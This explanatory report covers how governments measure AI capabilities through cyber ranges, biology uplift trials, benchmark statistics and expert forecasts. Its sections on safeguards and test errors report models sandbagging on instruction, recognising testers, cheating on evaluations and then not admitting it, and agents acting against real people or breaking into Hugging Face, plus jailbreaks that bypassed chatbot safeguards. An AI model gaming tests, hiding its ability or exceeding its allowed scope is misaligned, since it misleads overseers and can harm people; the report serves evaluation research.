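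All three errors were in the same direction. That could easily happen by chance, but the tests also have two faults that make progress look slower than it is. Token limits hide more capability in each new generation of models, and a saturated suite cannot measure improvement beyond its longest task. Until AISI corrects for these faults, planners should assume that its published doubling time is more likely to be too long than too short.

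AISI's tests may overstate how easily models would get through a well-defended network, even though they may also understate how capable the models are. Real companies with good security have people who notice an intrusion and respond to it, but every range so far has lacked them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders.

The ceiling exists partly because ranges take so long to build. Zero Energy took five months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the best models will be able to do tasks twice as long by the time such a range is ready, and if they double every 2.9 months, more than three times as long. A range that is just out of reach of today's models will therefore probably be obsolete when it opens. To avoid this, AISI would have to build ranges so difficult that every current model scores zero, with enough intermediate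 steps to measure how quickly newer models make partial progress.

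## Biology and chemistry tests, from exam questions to laboratory trials

AISI can let a model attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, because a realistic attempt would be dangerous and illegal, and because a language model needs a person to do the laboratory work. Testers instead use harmless substitutes to measure some of the skills involved. Exam questions are the cheapest method but least resemble a real attempt. Laboratory trials with novices come closest, but they take months.

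### Exam questions

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience also answered the questions, and their scores of 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry are the expert baseline. Some questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for advice. A separate test adds images of the kind a novice might send from the laboratory.

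| Test | Experts | Best models, late 2025 | First model to beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | about 61% | Early 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | about 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |

According to AISI, the models scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts on the first test and almost 90 percent higher on the second. These are relative differences, so the models' percentage scores can be calculated from the experts' scores. On the first test, the experts' 38 percent multiplied by 1.6 gives about 61 percent for the best model result.

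These results show that models know a great deal of laboratory science, but they are weaker evidence that a model knows more than a specialist. An expert on bacteria also has to answer questions on many other subjects, which is probably one reason the experts scored so low. The tests also don't measure uplift, because nobody checked how well an ordinary person with a search engine would do.

The questions also can no longer show that a model is too weak to help, because every frontier model that AISI tests now beats the experts at troubleshooting.

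Newer tests are meant to be closer to everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older benchmarks rely on images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what people see in the lab.

### Writing a protocol

AISI asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments, for procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses. AI graders score the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. These trials show that a competent person could make the instructions work, but not that a beginner could.

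AISI also compared two groups of non-experts who wrote protocols for recovering a virus, one with frontier models and one with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in success rates depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10 percent of that group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would put the model group at 34 percent, and if 40 percent had, it would put the model group at 76 percent.

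### Novices at a computer

Such a study measures uplift by comparing people who have a model with a group that has only the internet. In 2024, RAND published one of the first such comparisons for biological weapons, a red-team exercise in which people play the attacker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that if the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would still have appeared 64 percent of the time. With only 15 teams, though, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

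Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights then ran a much bigger exercise, with 527 participants and an unreleased model. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most participants had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Experts scored their plans without knowing who had used the model. The team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when participants planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan.

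By that standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology or chemistry, but it did in the radiological part of the study. The developers changed the model, retested it and reported that it no longer crossed the threshold. A rule this strict produces few false alarms but more misses. In chemistry, for instance, the model improved the non-scientific side of plans that participants had already written, but not enough on both counts to qualify. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert quality in 69 percent of the chemistry cases, so good instruction did not reliably produce better plans.

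A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, all done at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them, so most answers were still wrong.

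The models often did better alone than the novices in the study did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. This affects how the laboratory results should be interpreted.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence but used only harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants got goals but no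 instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or raising them from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

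Most of the other measurements modestly favour AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 62 percent, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, so there was a fair chance that one would look significant by luck. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

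The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets far into a procedure counts at every step along the way. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at most of the steps.

AISI says that in its own laboratory studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without a success rate for people who had no model, these results don't measure uplift. The link between use and success could also exist because determined people both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavy use and success in the cell-growing task.

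### How little a null result rules out

Active Site's trial had far more participants than earlier laboratory studies, but it was still too small, because so few people completed the tasks. A short calculation shows the problem. Suppose 80 people work without AI and 80 with it, 5 percent succeed without it, and AI really does double that to 10 percent. The expected result is four successes against eight. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

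√(0.05 × 0.95 / 80 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 80) ≈ 0.0415

In a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level, an observed difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.645 × 0.0415, or about 6.8 percentage points. The true difference is 5 points, so the trial detects it only if chance adds more than 1.8 points, which happens about a third of the time. Otherwise, the researchers would report no significant effect, even though the tool had doubled the success rate. To detect the doubling 80 percent of the time, they would need about 340 people in each group.

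Hong and colleagues calculated after their trial that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Outside experts had also expected a larger effect than the trial found, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

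The trial gives some reassurance, because an effect as large as the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer tasks lies well outside its intervals. Whether a possible factor of two is reassuring depends on how many people would try and for how long. Real attackers could take more than eight weeks. But Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, so its success rates probably overstate what a novice could do alone.

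Null results also go out of date faster than positive ones. If a model helps novices, its successors probably will too, but a finding that it doesn't help applies only to that model and perhaps to weaker ones. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, so an official who cites it in December 2026 is relying on evidence about models more than a year old.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

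The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing something or watching someone else do it. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph.

But tacit knowledge doesn't explain the pattern of successes very well. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique, and researchers had expected novices to find it hard. Yet more than half of them managed it without AI, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right pieces and reagents, which a model should be able to do from text, but the models often gave wrong answers.

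*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and concludes that frequent bad advice was part of the problem. I find this more convincing than an explanation based on skill alone, because it accounts for both tasks.

Exam scores also don't measure how errors add up over a long procedure. If a model's advice on each step is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that it is right on all 20 steps of a procedure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. An experienced biologist would catch some of the mistakes, but a novice often can't. A novice also may not know what to ask, whereas experts write the questions in most benchmarks and include the relevant details. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests for similar reasons that people with some university training in biology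 may gain more from AI than complete beginners. Active Site's trial could not test this properly because it admitted only novices.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should reduce it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. In one example, a newer model picks the correct DNA pieces and assembly method, while a mid-2025 model got both wrong. This is good evidence that bad advice is now a smaller obstacle, but it doesn't show how many more novices would finish the work. Measuring that would take another trial.

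Simulations can partly substitute for laboratory trials. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow using harmless organisms OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. A simulation can reveal planning mistakes, but not handling errors such as dropping a sample or contaminating a dish.

Some biosecurity researchers think governments should stop counting on inexperience as a barrier to misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry. One success shows that an amateur can do such work, but it is weak evidence of how often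 amateurs fail, because failures rarely become case studies. The low completion rates in Active Site's trial are better evidence of that, at least for 2025.

### Safeguards and the congressional test

The models in Active Site's trial ran without safety filters, so the trial did not test how well safeguards work. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, though the effort varied a lot. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

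AISI's later work also examines safeguards. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools withhold technical details to prevent misuse, but this is less effective if general-purpose agents can reconstruct the tools from limited information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced a test of whether they can. In a second study, published the same day, AISI found that removing selected data before training worked as a safeguard for open protein models, but that further training might undo it.

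*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with input from the US testing centre. It tests whether models help with questions that could serve either research or harm, and whether they recognise the risk. A poor result could therefore reflect a model's weak judgment as well as its skill in chemistry.

The best-known official test of safeguards covered bombings and attacks on the electricity grid rather than biology. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the congressional watchdog released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok carried out that spring. Two of the chatbots produced information for a bombing and two for grid attacks. In every case the investigators set off the safeguards and then got past them with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours, and GAO used experts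 and other methods to check that the information was viable.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI evaluation measured and which claims that supports. In GAO's test, safeguards failed in all four cases, which proves that safeguards on popular products can fail, but four cases are far too few to estimate how often. The test gives weaker support to a claim about capability. GAO says that the information was not new and that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months, but the test had no comparison group using a search engine, so it did not measure uplift.

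The result may also overstate how easily someone could get similar help with a biological weapon. AISI found that developers generally defend their models better against biological misuse than against other kinds, and that the biological safeguards often take much longer to break.

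## Why a test can understate or overstate a model

In the biology studies, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Professional testers can also fail to get a model's best performance, so a score depends partly on how well they ran the test. Other mistakes raise scores, and chance can raise or lower them.

### Poor tools and unfinished models

To measure the effect of better elicitation on its cyber tests, AISI staff spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools they gave to one leading model. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no increase in the token limit. AISI's best set-up reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens that an unrefined one used.

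The effect has been larger in programming. AISI found that in late 2024 the best tools from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public benchmark, by almost 40 percent. New models with basic tools scored below the previous generation with the best tools, so a government that tested a new model with basic tools could have recorded a lower score than the public was already getting from an older one. The gap between basic tools and the best tools had narrowed by late 2025, but AISI could not tell whether tools had become less important or the benchmark was saturated.

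AISI says it may generally underestimate what models can do. It often can't fine-tune them (train them further for a task), and it doesn't always build special tools. The token limit on its cyber tests also lowers the measured time horizon by a factor of about seven.

Governments also test some models before the developer has finished them. An early version can fail where a later one succeeds, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower. AISI's trends report gives no general figure for this error, but it describes an error in the opposite direction. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version and plotted its score at the original release date. This makes the early models look more capable than they were and progress since then look slower than it was.

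### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. They can fail at dangerous tasks while doing as well as usual on harmless ones, so a tester can't detect sandbagging by looking for a general drop in performance.

There is much less evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being told to. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform. This suggests that models openly plan to underperform in fewer than about one run in 900, but only if the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were a fair sample, and neither assumption is safe. Monitors that read a model's output have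 trouble telling sandbagging from genuine mistakes, especially on hard tasks, and a model can sandbag without writing down that it intends to. Detectors that examine a model's internal activity worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model using tools.

In a few of those transcripts, the model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. In April 2026 AISI described running an open-source AI agent in an isolated part of its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This shows that an agent can recognise a testing body, but not that recognition changes its score. A model that suspects a test might score lower because it is more cautious, or higher because it tries harder.

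### Leaked questions and lenient graders

Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include public test questions and their answers. An analysis by NE2NE, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, checked 17 models on 18 public benchmarks for signs of this by asking them to fill in missing words. It found contamination in 57.3 percent of 4,590 pairings of a model with a question. However, it used only about 15 questions per model on each benchmark, and a capable model can sometimes guess a missing word without having seen the question. The analysis also doesn't show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

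Open models lagged about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. If leaked questions explain the whole difference, they added roughly four months of apparent progress on the public benchmarks.

Automatic graders, which are often language models themselves, can accept wrong answers. These errors matter most when the model being tested rarely succeeds. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. A model that is right 80 percent of the time scores 81 percent, but a model that is never right scores 5 percent, and officials may conclude that it has begun to acquire a dangerous capability. Error rates differ between graders, so testers have to measure them by having people mark a sample of the same answers.

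Some models get the right answer by cheating. They search for the answer online, switch off a check that their program fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the study tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 percent. CyberScoop reported that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

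A 14.1 percent cheating rate can inflate a score by less than 14.1 points, because some attempts to cheat fail and others occur on tasks the model would have solved honestly. In a hacking test, getting around the rules may also take hacking skill, though perhaps not the skill the task was meant to measure.

### Tasks that are too tidy

Test tasks usually have clear instructions and a definite end. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton response to draft US guidance on testing, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It argues that accuracy alone is not enough and cites a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in real use than on benchmarks. It describes its findings as preliminary, and field reports don't show how large the gap is on average.

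How much unreliability matters depends on the user. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10 percent of attempts. If a test allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass, the model's score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. That figure is closer to what matters for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the 10 percent figure is more relevant to an employer who needs the work done correctly the first time.

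### Few tasks, and tasks that resemble each other

Even a test with none of these faults covers only a sample of tasks. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50 percent, this is about 11 percentage points with 20 tasks and 3.5 points with 200.

The usual formula for error bars can mislead when a test has very few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and one of its examples is a benchmark with only 20. If a model gets all 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. But a model that can do only 86 percent of such tasks would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

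The formula also assumes that each result is independent, which is false when a model attempts the same task several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences. Results that belong together form a cluster, and the clustered standard error is

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of runs, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two runs, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different runs at the same task and counts each pair in both orders.

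Suppose a model attempts each of four tasks five times. It passes every attempt at two tasks and fails every attempt at the other two, so it scores 50 percent over 20 attempts.

- The ordinary calculation gives SE₀² = 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125, so SE₀ is about 11 points.
- Each task has 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of runs, and each pair adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four tasks together add 20, which divided by 20² is 0.05.
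- The clustered standard error is √(0.0125 + 0.05) = 0.25, or 25 points.

This is the same error as from running four tasks once each, because repeating a task whose result never changes provides no information about other tasks.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. In two, each cluster is a group of questions about the same passage, and in MGSM it is a group of translations of the same math problem. The last column, calculated from Miller's ratios, shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

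| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

AISI's trends report averages the ten runs at each task and then treats each task as one observation. That works if the tasks are independent, but if several depend on the same hacking technique, the error bars will still be too narrow.

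Repeating the same tasks is also a poor substitute for adding new ones. In an example where task difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that running each task K times multiplies the squared standard error from a single run by (1 + 2/K)/3. Ten runs reduce it by 60 percent, but even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 67 percent. When two models attempt the same questions, testers can gain precision without running more tests by comparing the models question by question.

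### This test, or all tasks like it

The right error bar depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the test's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions like them). In the four-task example, benchmark accuracy is almost certainly close to 50 percent, because the model gave the same result every time, but generalized accuracy could easily be 25 or 75 percent. Officials nearly always need to know generalized accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to AISI's tasks.

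NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, as CAISI's item response method does. These often give narrower error bars for generalized accuracy but rely on more assumptions about the questions. NIST also used them to show that, on the science test GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty levels set by the question writers were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for AI models. If the same is true of hacking tasks, the time a human expert needs for a task is a rough guide to its difficulty for AI.

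### Why failure proves less than success

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can do so with the tools and budget it had, and no later test can disprove that. If it fails, it may be unable to do the task, but it is also possible that the prompt was poor, the budget was too small, the version was unfinished, or the model refused or held back.

Chance can also make a test understate a model. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, and one that succeeds in 26 percent will still do so about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a dangerous capability therefore takes much more testing than showing that it exists.

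A model's failure on a test is more informative when the testers have tried hard to make it succeed. If specialists spend weeks improving the model's tools and raise the token limit until extra tokens stop helping, and the model still gets stuck at the first step, it probably lacks the capability. A failure in one quick run with default settings shows almost nothing.

A single success is also a weak basis for labour policy. A model that once drafted a sound contract may still make too many mistakes for a law firm to rely on it.

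### What testers do about these errors

In January 2026, NIST opened a draft guide for public comment with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guide covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results. In July, the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies, built on the guide in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

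The network advises testers to keep the tasks they use to improve prompts separate from the tasks they report. Otherwise, they may find prompts that suit those questions and overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of tasks for the final result. In a small test of 50 tasks, that would leave only 10 to 15, and the standard error at a score of 50 percent would rise from 7 points to between 13 and 16. The network also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements and reading transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test. NIST reports that CAISI has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

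NIST started a programme in July to guard against leaked questions by testing models on data developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers can contribute new data and tasks.

Realistic conditions reduce the risk of understating a model but can be dangerous. In a cyber evaluation, AISI gave models the internet access a human attacker would have and switched off the developers' filters. In a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluations around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The limits make tests safer but could lower scores on tasks where an attacker would look something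 up online.

On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it considers most urgent. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI's main concern is timing. It says progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, and risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test shortly before release comes too late for these early risks, as it would have for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July during internal testing. AISI does not want to impose requirements, but hopes the practices will later inform formal standards.

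GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. These evaluators could follow a model through development, whereas most outside testers have used models only through an external interface.

Some of these errors have not yet been measured reliably. The network says that measuring how often models recognise a test without mentioning it is an open research problem. The effect of testing an early version should be much easier to measure. Testers could repeat a few tasks on the released model, with the same tools and budget, and publish the difference in results.

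## Asking experts what AI can do and when

Governments have to rely on expert judgement for abilities that no test covers and for models that nobody has trained yet. They can have experts rate current AI on a scale, question a panel repeatedly until its answers settle, or collect probabilities and check them later against events. Only the last method shows how accurate the experts were. So far, forecasters have mostly expected AI to pass tests later than it did, and they have overestimated some of its effects in the world and underestimated others.

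### Nine scales for current AI

The OECD's AI capability indicators, released in June 2025, compare AI with people on nine human abilities. Each ability has a scale from 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to 5, for AI that can do everything people can do in that area. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The group used benchmarks and competitions where it could, but relied more on its own judgement for social interaction and creativity, which have few formal tests.

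AI gets a level only if the best systems reliably show most of the abilities in that level's description. The ratings below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* and describe AI as of November 2024.

| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Chatbots such as GPT-4o, which only just qualified because they reasoned poorly and invented facts |
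| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models, which could generalise but did not learn from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Systems that coped with modest changes in lighting and shape |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a program that plays board games |
| Problem solving | 2 | Older rule-based programs, for tasks such as planning deliveries |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots and social robots |
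| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models, which struggled with unfamiliar information |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial machines |

The ratings are so close together partly because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels of each scale and what remained at the upper levels, so the best systems of 2024 were likely to land near the middle. A 3 for both language and vision therefore doesn't mean that AI was equally close to human ability in both.

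The table also doesn't describe any single system. Chatbots alone would have scored 2 for creativity, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* rates them 1 for problem solving. An official who took the ratings to describe ChatGPT in 2024 would have overrated it on both.

Some of the ratings are almost certainly too low now. The experts gave language models lower ratings for problem solving because the models were unreliable. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into Zero Energy in every run, which required a long series of connected decisions. The ratings for robots may be less out of date, because a model's success at hacking or mathematics is weak evidence of how well a machine handles objects.

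The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. In June 2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure of job exposure built on the indicators but mentioned no revised ratings. *The OECD AI exposure measure* finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative jobs, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that need contextual judgement and complex decisions. If these results use the 2024 ratings, they probably understate how exposed the second group of jobs is now.

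The indicators suit education ministries, which need a stable comparison with human skills and can wait a year or two for an update. They do little to help detect dangerous capabilities, because none of the nine scales covers hacking or laboratory biology.

### How a Delphi survey reaches agreement

The OECD scales describe what AI can do now. For forecasts, governments have often used Delphi surveys, a method that RAND developed in the 1950s and Japan's government has used for its national technology surveys.

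The organisers ask each expert the same questions separately, such as what year AI will reach some milestone. They then send everyone the group's median answer and the range of the middle half of answers, usually with the reasons people gave. In the next round, each expert can keep or change their answer, and those still far from the median explain why. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing much. The experts answer anonymously, so they feel less pressure to defer to the most senior person on the panel.

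The answers nearly always get closer together. Suppose five experts each move halfway towards the median between the first round and the second.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 | 2050 | 2034 | 22 years |
| Second round | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 | 2034 | 11 years |

The experts' disagreement halved between the two rounds, but their median forecast didn't change. If AI reaches the milestone in 2027, that median is seven years late, and Expert A's error has grown from one year to four. A minister might mistake the smaller disagreement for greater certainty.

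Feedback makes the median answer more accurate only if the experts who know least change their minds most. This can happen when someone's written reasons include a fact that others had missed, but not when experts change their answers because they dislike disagreeing with the group, or when everyone has read the same optimistic or pessimistic articles.

A larger panel doesn't solve this problem either. If all the experts share an error of b years, and their individual errors vary independently around it with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

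b² + σ²/n

If experts' forecasts share an error of 6 years and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 years, the average forecast of a 16-person panel will typically be off by √(6² + 8²/16), or 6.3 years. Increasing the panel to 64 people reduces this only to 6.1 years.

A follow-up to Active Site's laboratory trial shows how close such agreement can be. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial and later showed them its result and each other's answers. Then 65 of them predicted what percentage of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. The median was 7 percent, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a range equal to about one person in a group of 77 novices. The forecasters were relying on a trial in which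 four people with AI had succeeded, using models that were already out of date.

### The 2022 tournament

Much of the current work on scored forecasts grew out of a tournament on forecasting world events, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators called the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters superforecasters. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, and researchers have since compared specialists with people like them.

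In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an independent research group, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers with others of their own type and could revise them. Groups of superforecasters then joined groups of specialists to discuss the forecasts again, and participants could revise their answers one last time.

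Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
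| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' answers would have a Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists' 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less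 accurate for climate technology.

The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the settled questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A ministry with good past data should therefore extend the trend before it pays for a panel, and ask the panel mainly why the trend might break.

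### Surveys that came closer

An earlier experiment also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts how the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark performance from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and continued to do so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was among the best calibrated.

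People who already expected rapid progress have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on machine-learning research problems (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and on the mathematics test FrontierMath (40 percent against 40.7). Their forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, was too high (88 percent against 80.9). Forecasting only one year ahead also helped them.

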